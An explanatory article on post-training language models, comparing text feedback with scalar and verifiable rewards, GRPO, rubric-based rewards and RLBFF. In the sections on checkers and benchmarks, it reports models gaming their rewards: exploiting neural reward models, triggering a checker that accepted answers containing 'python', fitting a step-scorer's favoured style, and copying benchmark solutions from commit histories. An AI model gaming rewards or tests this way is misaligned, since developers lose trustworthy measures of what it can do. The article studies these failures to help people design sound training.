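# Training language models on verbal feedback, compared with scalar verifiable rewards

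## What verbal feedback and scalar rewards are

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, and much of this now uses reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is usually one number for the whole answer, called a *scalar reward*. It can come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they tend to prefer. It can also come from an automatic check, such as matching the final answer or running unit tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLVR with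 gains in domains that allow these checks, and the older training on preferences mostly with improvements in style.

*Verbal feedback* is a comment on a model's answer in the form of text. It may come from the user, another language model acting as a judge, or a tool such as a compiler.

A user might ask a model for a cover letter, then reply that the facts are right, but the opening is stiff and the letter is too long. This verbal feedback contains three judgements about different qualities, one good and two bad, and indicates what should change. For a maths problem with a known result, a short program can compare the model's final line with that result and return a scalar reward of 1 or 0, which is a complete judgement of that line. Someone could also score the letter, perhaps at 0.6, but a short, lively letter with a wrong date might get the same score, so the score alone wouldn't show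 which qualities were good or bad.

### How a number changes a model

The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far, and then samples one. For example, after "I am writing to", it might give "express" a probability of 0.7 and "apply" 0.2. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers *y* to a prompt *x* is called a *policy*, written π(y | x). A *rollout* is one answer that the model samples during training. Training is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the current version of the model.

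A *policy gradient* method shifts those probabilities. In the form that Lambert gives, with the prompt and tokens written out, the rule is:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and J for the expected reward. The gradient of log π is the direction to move the parameters to make token *y_t* more likely. The *advantage* A multiplies this gradient, so a positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger advantage in either direction strengthens the effect.

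The advantage measures how much better an answer did than some baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains another copy of the model to predict that baseline token by token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the extra copy. It samples several answers to the same prompt and takes their mean reward as the baseline:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

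If the model tries the maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. *DeepSeekMath* also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, write the advantage as just the reward minus the mean. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

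GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. If a wrong solution has nine sound lines and an error in the tenth, training makes all ten less likely. If a cover letter scores below its group's mean, training makes its accurate facts less likely along with its stiff opening. Working out which parts of an answer caused its success or failure is called *credit assignment*. Finer scores help with this. When *DeepSeekMath* scored each reasoning step instead of only the finished answer, a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better on both benchmarks in the comparison.

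Training also needs a measure of how far the model has moved. *KL divergence* compares two probability distributions p and q by averaging the logarithm of p/q over outcomes drawn from p:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when p and q agree, and it is not symmetric. If p splits evenly between two openings for the letter and q favours one of them 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51 with p first and 0.37 with q first. Its classic use is as a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, to avoid over-optimising a flawed reward. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models now turn this penalty off.

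*Distillation* also uses KL divergence, to train a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. The student gets a target for every token, which gives it much more information than a single reward at the end. Several recent models finish their post-training this way. Lambert counts nine specialist teachers for the single student that became Kimi K3, and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

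In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model as the policy, but with extra information in its prompt. For example, a copy with the user's comment on the letter in its prompt will probably give "I am writing to express my interest" a lower probability than a copy without it. Training can then move the second copy's probabilities toward the first's. The copy with the comment is called a *feedback-conditioned teacher*, and the comment is *privileged information* because the policy will not have the comment when it is deployed.

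### The reward hypothesis

The policy gradient multiplies a gradient by the advantage, which must be a number, so it cannot directly use a comment such as "the opening is stiff". When Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004, algorithms could use feedback only after it had been converted to a scalar (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*). The hypothesis gave a principle for this practice, that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the learner receives.

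Whether this is true depends on what one accepts as a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as an ordering over histories (everything an agent observes and does) and over gambles between histories. They prove that a reward can reproduce the ordering exactly when the ordering obeys five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

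- The ordering must rank any two options, though a tie is allowed.
- It must contain no cycles.
- It must not change when one mixes both options with the same third option.
- For any middling option there must be some gamble between a better and a worse one that is exactly as good.

The fifth axiom, which concerns time, requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories scale the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

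*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) had earlier shown that the usual step-by-step reward cannot express some goals. These cases matter less for language models, because whoever scores an answer normally reads all of it. Bowling and colleagues point out that a reward that may depend on the whole history needs only the four older axioms.

Goals with several parts are more troublesome, and the comment on the cover letter concerns such a goal. A user may want the most persuasive letter that is still factually accurate. Bowling and colleagues give a numerical example of this type of constraint. They rank options by their average on a main reward, but place any option whose average on a second reward is below zero beneath all those that comply. Option A averages 0.5 on the main reward and 0 on the second. Option B averages 1 and −1, so it breaks the constraint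 and ranks below A. Each is then mixed half and half with option C, which averages 0 and 1. A's mixture averages 0.25 and 0.5, and B's averages 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so B's now ranks higher. Mixing both options with C in the same proportion has reversed their ranking, which cannot happen when options are ranked by the average of a single number.

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar reward given at each step can express certain tasks, including some with several objectives. Bowling and colleagues treat such tasks as breaking their axioms. The disagreement seems to be less about the mathematics than about whether a preference ordering that breaks those axioms should count as a goal.

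The case for training on text feedback does not require the reward hypothesis to be false. Even if a single number could capture the user's taste in cover letters and rank them correctly, the model would still have to find out by trial and error that the opening was the problem. Song and colleagues argue that the usual reward provides only one bit of information per rollout, though they grant that reinforcement learning on so little has worked remarkably well at scale. The lack of information becomes a serious problem when the model cannot yet do the task. A full demonstration, here a finished letter by a skilled writer, is informative but expensive. Text feedback falls between scalar rewards and demonstrations.

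### Where the comment goes

The simplest way to use a comment is to put it in the prompt and ask for another attempt. Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, are the standard examples. In Self-Refine, the model repeatedly criticises and revises its own output. In Reflexion, an agent writes verbal feedback on its attempt and keeps it in a memory for later attempts. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so without the memory the model repeats the same faults for the next user. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), reports that Reflexion reached 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The survey also collects evidence that self-criticism gets worse where critic and writer share blind spots, and it warns that poor lessons in a memory go on causing mistakes.

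Lasting improvement in the model itself requires training, and the established method first reduces the comment to a number. An *LLM judge* might score the letter 0.6, perhaps using a *rubric* (a written list of criteria). Or an annotator picks the better of two letters, and a reward model learns from the choice. Training then uses only the number. The alternative is to train on the words themselves. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, draws a similar distinction in earlier work on feedback, between methods that only revise outputs and methods that change a model. It also lists recent studies that use written critiques and scalar rewards in the same training run.

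Tayal and colleagues sort the field by when language takes effect: it can define the task before any attempt, guide an attempt in progress, or change the model in training. Their example is a coding agent that has to resolve a bug report. The report sets the goal. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Later, its developers train the model on the successful and failed runs. The same error message can therefore help the agent during one attempt and have a lasting effect if developers use it in training.

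Within training, the survey orders methods by how much of the comment they keep. The last column applies that order to the cover letter.

| Family of methods | What training uses | What becomes of the comment on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-conditioned modelling | The full comment and the revised answer | It stays whole, next to the new letter |
| Self-improvement | Answers that pass a filter | It decides whether to keep the letter as an example |
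| Process supervision | A score for each step | A low mark for the opening, a higher one for the facts |
| Preference shaping | A choice between two answers | A verdict that some other letter is better |

The table orders methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep, which is not the same as how much the model learns. Process supervision discards the words but still clearly outperforms a single outcome score in the studies that Tayal and colleagues cite, because its scores show where the errors are. Self-distillation is hard to place in the table because the teacher reads the full comment but the policy receives only a target for each token. A model that trains on full critiques may learn to follow wrong ones, and the survey acknowledges that theory cannot yet predict when verbal feedback improves learning at all.

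### What is in the prompt at test time

How to judge a training method depends on what information the model will have when it is used. Sometimes that includes real feedback. A coding agent can compile its program, read the error and try again, so developers want it to be good at using feedback.

In other cases the prompt describes the wanted answer in general terms. Luo and colleagues train a model to write answers that fit a description like this. The user states in advance the praise a good answer would deserve, for instance that the code is correct, efficient and compact. For the cover letter, the prompt would ask for accurate facts, a lively opening and a short text. Nobody has read the letter yet, so the description contains no information about it.

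Most often there is nothing. The user asks for a cover letter and expects a good one straight away. Song and colleagues write this aim as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

where *x* is the bare task and *y* the first answer. *Performance without feedback*, in this sense, is the main concern when one compares comments with scores. A scalar reward leaves nothing in the prompt either, so only here do the two kinds of training face the same test.

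Gains from training with feedback can be misleading. Song and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning on short conversations in which the model answered, received feedback and answered again. The second answers improved, but the first answers hardly did. The model had become better at using feedback, which is of little benefit to a user who types a single request and gives no feedback.

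## Deciding whether a checkable score is enough: mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, a scalar reward of 1 or 0 can capture most of what a user wants, because the goal is close to binary. Someone who asks for the solution of an equation wants the right value, and a value that is almost right is usually useless.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, points out that a checking program uses almost no compute, returns the same score every time, and doesn't require a second model. Developers also know exactly how the score is computed, which helps them work out why a training run has gone wrong.

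Repeatability matters because GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's mean, which makes sense only if all the scores are on one scale. A score of 1 for a maths answer means the same thing for every attempt at every problem. If a judge gives one cover letter 0.6 and another 0.7, the second letter may be better, or the judge might give different scores on a second reading.

Judges can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, including one in which LLM judges approved a response that consisted of a single colon. Another compared two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model in the same role accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. If errors like these are random,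 they multiply the average training signal by

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. J comes to about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the language model, so the language model's signal is a little over half as strong. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero training makes it worse.

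There is a mathematical advantage too. Training aims to raise the expected reward, and a standard identity turns the gradient of that quantity into an average over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, but averaging over a few samples gives an unbiased *Monte Carlo* estimate of the sum. Any single batch points somewhat in the wrong direction, but these errors average out over many batches. The reward R appears only as a multiplier, so it can come from any program. Subtracting the group's mean reward preserves the direction of the expected gradient and, with eight rollouts, shrinks it to 7/8 of its size. Some other common additions, such as dividing by the standard deviation and clipping large updates, introduce bias.

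When the reward is correctness, the expected reward is the model's success rate on its first answer, which is what the user cares about. With a learned reward model, the gradient estimate is still unbiased, but it shows how to raise the reward model's scores, which may differ from what the user cares about. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small update improves expected reward only to the extent that it follows the gradient of expected reward. Training on a comment doesn't guarantee an improvement, because it moves the model toward a target that may not earn a higher reward.

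### From Tülu 3 to standard practice

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the usual set-up for reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They presented this as a simpler form of earlier work, some of which had already used the results of running code. Their training set had about 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 instructions with constraints that a program could check.

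The gains were narrow. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, but the verifiable reward worked better alone.

Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported a far larger effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and, without first showing it any worked solutions, used GRPO with two rule-based rewards to train it into R1-Zero. One rewarded correctness, which a program checked by comparing the final answer or running test cases. The other rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from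 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer and it began to recheck its own steps, although it was not directly rewarded for either. The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) calls RLVR a standard component of training pipelines, and Gupta and Joshi write that it underpins most open reasoning models. RLVR is now one training stage among several. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trains specialist models with GRPO, then distils more than ten of them into one. DeepSeek uses rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and a model that scores outputs against rubrics for other tasks.

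Some of the published evidence for RLVR is weaker than it looks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, while training it on correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and even the Qwen gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete over half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text. This is a problem for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

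Tests on new problems are more convincing, because a model cannot improve on them by memorising its training problems. Adhinarta and colleagues split LiveCodeBench's programming problems in half, trained on one half with GRPO and tested on the other. Accuracy on the unseen problems rose modestly, by 3.7 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.9 for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 for Olmo-3-7B, averaged over four runs each.

### When every answer gets the same score

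When all eight answers that GRPO samples for a problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, which is about 85% at a 2% success rate.

The amount of information in a single reward shrinks in the same way. *Binary entropy* measures how much one learns, on average, from an outcome that can go two ways:

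$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with identical rewards | Bits per reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.47 |
| 98% | 85% | 0.14 |

A pass/fail reward gives at most one bit per rollout on average, the figure critics of scalar rewards often cite, and only when the model is right half the time. If the model succeeds on 2% of attempts, a failure gives almost no information because it was expected. A success gives 5.6 bits but happens only about once in fifty attempts.

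The table is symmetric, so problems that are too easy are as useless as problems that are too hard. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), rewards that scored only the outcome saturated within a few steps, leaving the model little to learn from.

At a 2% success rate, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 rollouts reduces the share of all-wrong groups from 85% to 27%, but requires eight times as much sampling. Some training systems discard groups with identical rewards, but this doesn't save the compute already used to generate the answers.

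The groups that remain also give biased estimates of the advantage. If one answer in eight is right, the group's mean is 0.125, although the true success rate may be 0.02. The right answer then gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 0.98. Gupta and Joshi cite work showing that comparisons within groups systematically underestimate advantages on hard problems and overestimate them on easy ones. This is unfortunate because the model has the most to learn from hard problems.

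R1-Zero mostly avoided this problem because its base model could already solve some competition problems. At its average success rate of 15.6%, only about 7% of groups of 16 answers would be all wrong, but a problem the model never solves would still provide no training signal. RLVR makes successes more frequent, so it can't begin to work on a problem until the model has solved it once. Text feedback can start earlier because someone can comment usefully on a wrong answer.

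### One score for thousands of tokens

Even when a group has both right and wrong answers, credit assignment remains a problem, and it gets worse as answers get longer. In R1-Zero's training, every token in an answer received the same advantage, although an answer could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536.

Training on a single score per answer works because the errors in credit partly cancel. A phrase such as "let x be the number of" appears in right and wrong answers alike, so training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it. A faulty step appears mainly in wrong answers, so its probability falls over time. This takes a large number of answers. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total.

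The problem is worse for agents. Suppose a coding agent opens the right file, finds the bug and writes a correct patch, but then deletes a file that the program needs. The tests fail, and training makes all of these actions less likely. Such a run may also take far longer than a maths answer, so developers can collect fewer runs over which these errors could cancel out. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for agents as typically rewarding only the final answer or task success. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that sparse, hard-to-verify rewards make training on long runs collapse or stall.

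One response is to keep scalar rewards and give more of them, for example one for each reasoning step or tool call. However, a maths problem comes with a final answer to check against but not with correct intermediate steps, so someone has to decide whether each step is good. Developers usually train another model to score the steps, which brings back the weaknesses of a judge. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of the reward a model gained from such a scorer disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers, which suggests that the model had learned a style the scorer favoured. *Lean4AgenticRL* tries to keep rewards exact by using a formal language to derive them for an agent's steps.

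### What the check leaves out

A "verifiable" task has a check, but the check may not cover the whole task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* calls the verifier "exact" in mathematics and code and a proxy nearly everywhere else. That contrast between domains is roughly right, but it overstates how exact the checkers people actually use are.

Maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, a checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. An answer can also match the reference despite faulty reasoning. Formal proofs remove that risk, but proof-checking software confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the user's intended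 problem.

How much a checker's errors matter depends mostly on whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy on simple arithmetic ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker, even though its reward was high. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that, in general, developers can't rely on what they observe during training to detect wrongly accepted answers. They also need audits, in which someone independently checks a sample of answers for correctness.

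Code is scored by running tests, which can reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from open Python projects. A model changes the code, and the benchmark runs tests that came with the project's own fix. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems.

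The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name crashes before the tests begin. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked things the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests checked fixes for three. The 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that models tended to fail. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and most of the 500 were not audited.

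OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

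The best models had scored 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of its tasks are broken, these models must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark, through lax tests, good guesses or prior knowledge of the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

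Both audits examined tests used for evaluation, but the same tests would do similar damage as rewards. If a test rejects every correct solution except those that use one function name, training teaches the model to guess names. If no program in a group uses that name, the whole group gets zero and the model learns nothing from the correct programs in it.

Test results also leave out qualities that matter to people who maintain the code. A clear program and a tangled one can both pass and receive the same score of 1. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues see the focus on correctness as the main limit on RLVR's scope, and give readability as an example of what a reward could cover instead.

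Finally, RLVR discards information the environment has already produced. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that crashes. The error message contains the type of error (a division by zero), the line where it happened and the input that caused it. A programmer could probably fix the bug from that alone. RLVR reduces the message to a reward of 0, the same reward it gives a program that solves the wrong problem entirely. Other methods do train on the message.

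### Questions to ask before training

A checkable score suits a task with one right outcome. That outcome can be written in different ways, as long as a program can recognise every acceptable version. Parts of a subjective task may also qualify. For example, a program can count the words in a cover letter, though it can't settle whether the letter is persuasive. Half of the Tülu 3 training prompts relied on constraints that a program can check in this way.

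A program must be able to check each answer quickly, because training may need millions of checks. A test suite that takes several minutes is a serious obstacle even if its results are always correct. *DeepSeek-R1* gives slow evaluation as the reason DeepSeek had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering, where the model improved little on its predecessor.

A developer can easily measure whether the model sometimes succeeds before training it. If none of 50 sampled answers to a problem is right, the success rate is probably below 6%, and most groups of eight answers will all be wrong and so provide no training signal. Easier problems, a stronger starting model or some worked examples may help. Without them, a comment on what went wrong is likely to be more useful than another score of zero.

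A checkable score can miss much of what users want. R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. DeepSeek then built R1 with additional examples, reward models for general requests and a reward for keeping to one language. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8%, hardly more than R1-Zero's 77.9%. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to a reference model's, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%. The language reward slightly lowered performance on the benchmarks, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read.

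## Reducing subjective feedback to a reward, and what is lost

Since no program can settle whether a cover letter is persuasive, developers collect opinions from users, paid reviewers and LLM judges.

Users comment while trying to get something done, and their comments are often hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues argue that mixed, emotional or uncertain feedback, such as "I'm so happy" or "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", is far more common than purely positive or negative feedback. Users also want different things, and a complaint may refer to an earlier answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback in conversations resulted from an unsatisfying answer, so it is at least evidence about quality. Training on it raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, but not on a harder benchmark.

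Paid reviewers write more systematically. Nvidia's open dataset HelpSteer3-Feedback, which Wang and colleagues use in *RLBFF*, has 40,821 samples. Each consists of a prompt, two answers and up to three comments on each answer. More than 7,000 people wrote these comments, which run from 50 to 250 words. Reviewers of the same answer still often pick out different points. LLM judges are cheap enough to comment on every rollout, but their reasons can be wrong even when their verdicts are right.

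### Learning a score from comparisons

The established method does without comments and trains a reward model on annotators' choices between two answers. The model gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts it until the scores predict the choices under the *Bradley-Terry* formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, there is a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A, and a 2-point gap raises that to 88%. The method needs a lot of data. Meta used a million comparisons for Llama 2, according to *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024).

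The first step records which response an annotator prefers, but not why. One annotator may prefer a letter because its facts are right and another because it is short, but both record the same choice. If half of the annotators prefer short letters and half prefer long ones, the best-fitting reward model gives both lengths the same score, which matches neither group's preference. The reward model has to infer the reasons from many examples, and it can get them wrong. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting.

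The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between scores, so the predictions stay the same. A score of −14.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### Scoring against a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues make the criteria explicit by having a language model write a rubric for each prompt before training, usually with access to a reference answer. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, which the model labels as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One prompt in their medical data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer gives a safe first dose of about 150. The rubric makes it essential to apply the formula and to recommend about 150,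 and important to explain why the patient gets only part of the calculated amount.

During training, an LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c_j* is 1 if the answer *y* meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w_j* is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They word the pitfalls so that an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to RLVR. Gunjal and colleagues also tried an "implicit" version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10.

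They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many science prompts. The baseline was trained on the judge's 1–10 rating without a rubric. The implicit version beat it by up to 31%, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the HealthBench gain may reflect that model's preferences. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable evidence because those questions have fixed answers.

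A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
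| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over the unaided rating comes from showing the judge a reference answer. Turning that reference into a rubric adds another 4.2 points. A rubric that a model writes without a reference does barely better than rating directly against the reference, although Gunjal and colleagues call the difference significant.

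### Opposite faults, equal totals

Suppose a developer scores cover letters on four criteria, using the same weights as Gunjal and colleagues.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C | Letter D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts are correct | 1.0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The opening is lively | 0.7 | no | yes | yes | no |
| It fits on one page | 0.7 | yes | no | yes | no |
| It mentions the company's work | 0.3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
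| **Reward** | | **0.74** | **0.74** | **0.63** | **0.37** |
| **Reward if correct facts weigh 2.0** | | **0.81** | **0.81** | **0.46** | **0.54** |

Letter A is short but stiff, and letter B is lively but too long. Each loses 0.7 of the 2.7 available points, so both get a reward of 0.74. If the four letters form one GRPO group, the mean reward is 0.62, and A and B each get an advantage of 0.12. Training then makes A's stiff opening and B's extra length more likely, along with the letters' good qualities.

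As in mathematics, these errors partly cancel over many rollouts. A lively opening adds 0.26 to the reward whatever else the letter contains, so lively openings should gradually become more common.

Letter C has a wrong date but is otherwise good, while letter D is accurate but fails everything else. C ranks above D even though accuracy has the highest weight, because the other three criteria together are worth 1.7. C's advantage is slightly positive, at about 0.01, so training makes the wrong date a little more likely. If the developer raises accuracy's weight to 2.0, D ranks above C and C's advantage drops to −0.20. Accuracy must weigh more than all the other criteria combined for an accurate letter always to beat an inaccurate one.

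Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. Their implicit version did best overall. Careful weighting made little difference in their tests. Removing the labels from the rubrics gave a score of 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics.

### Turning comments into yes-or-no questions

A rubric that a model writes in advance may miss what readers care about. Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF), which Wang and colleagues developed at Nvidia, starts from the human comments in HelpSteer3-Feedback instead. A language model extracts *principles* from each comment and gives every principle a verdict and a supporting quotation. If a reviewer liked a corrected program but wanted more explanation in the code, the result might be "follows the user's requirements: yes" and "includes inline comments: no". The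 verdicts are binary because people disagree about what a 3 or a 4 means on a five-point scale.

The team then discarded most of this material. They removed the 2.2% of principles whose quotations didn't match the comment, and the 13.8% that an answer only partially fulfilled. Finally, they kept a principle only if every other reviewer of the same answer had made a similar point. This last filter was by far the strictest, and only about 100,000 of the initial 1.2 million principles remained, or 33,000 counting similar ones once. Requiring agreement protects against one reviewer's odd opinion, but it also removes any fault that only one careful reviewer noticed.

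Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles against the original comments. Their majority view matched the extraction in 88.9% of cases, though the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another.

The reward model receives a prompt, an answer and one principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

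An answer with a 90% chance of meeting the principle gets a reward of 2.2, and one with a 50% chance gets 0. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a reward model can identify the better of two answers, this model scored 76.3%, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data scored 68.9%. On RM-Bench, a similar test, they scored 83.6% and 78.5% respectively.

In these tests, the RLBFF model received a principle suited to each category of question. When the team always gave it "accuracy of information" instead, its JudgeBench score fell to 70.9%, only two points above the Bradley-Terry model. Most of its lead on that benchmark therefore depended on matching the principle to the category. A developer who knows what matters for a task can specify it to the RLBFF model, but not to a Bradley-Terry model.

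Wang and colleagues also used RLBFF to train a policy, Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0% to 55.6% with RLBFF and to 47.5% with the Bradley-Terry model. RLBFF had an advantage in this comparison because they used the version of its reward model that reasons before giving a verdict, which takes roughly a hundred times as long.

### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

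A *generative reward model* writes a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Developers usually train it with RLVR, which rewards choices that match the human label. This check is weak because a random guess is right half the time.

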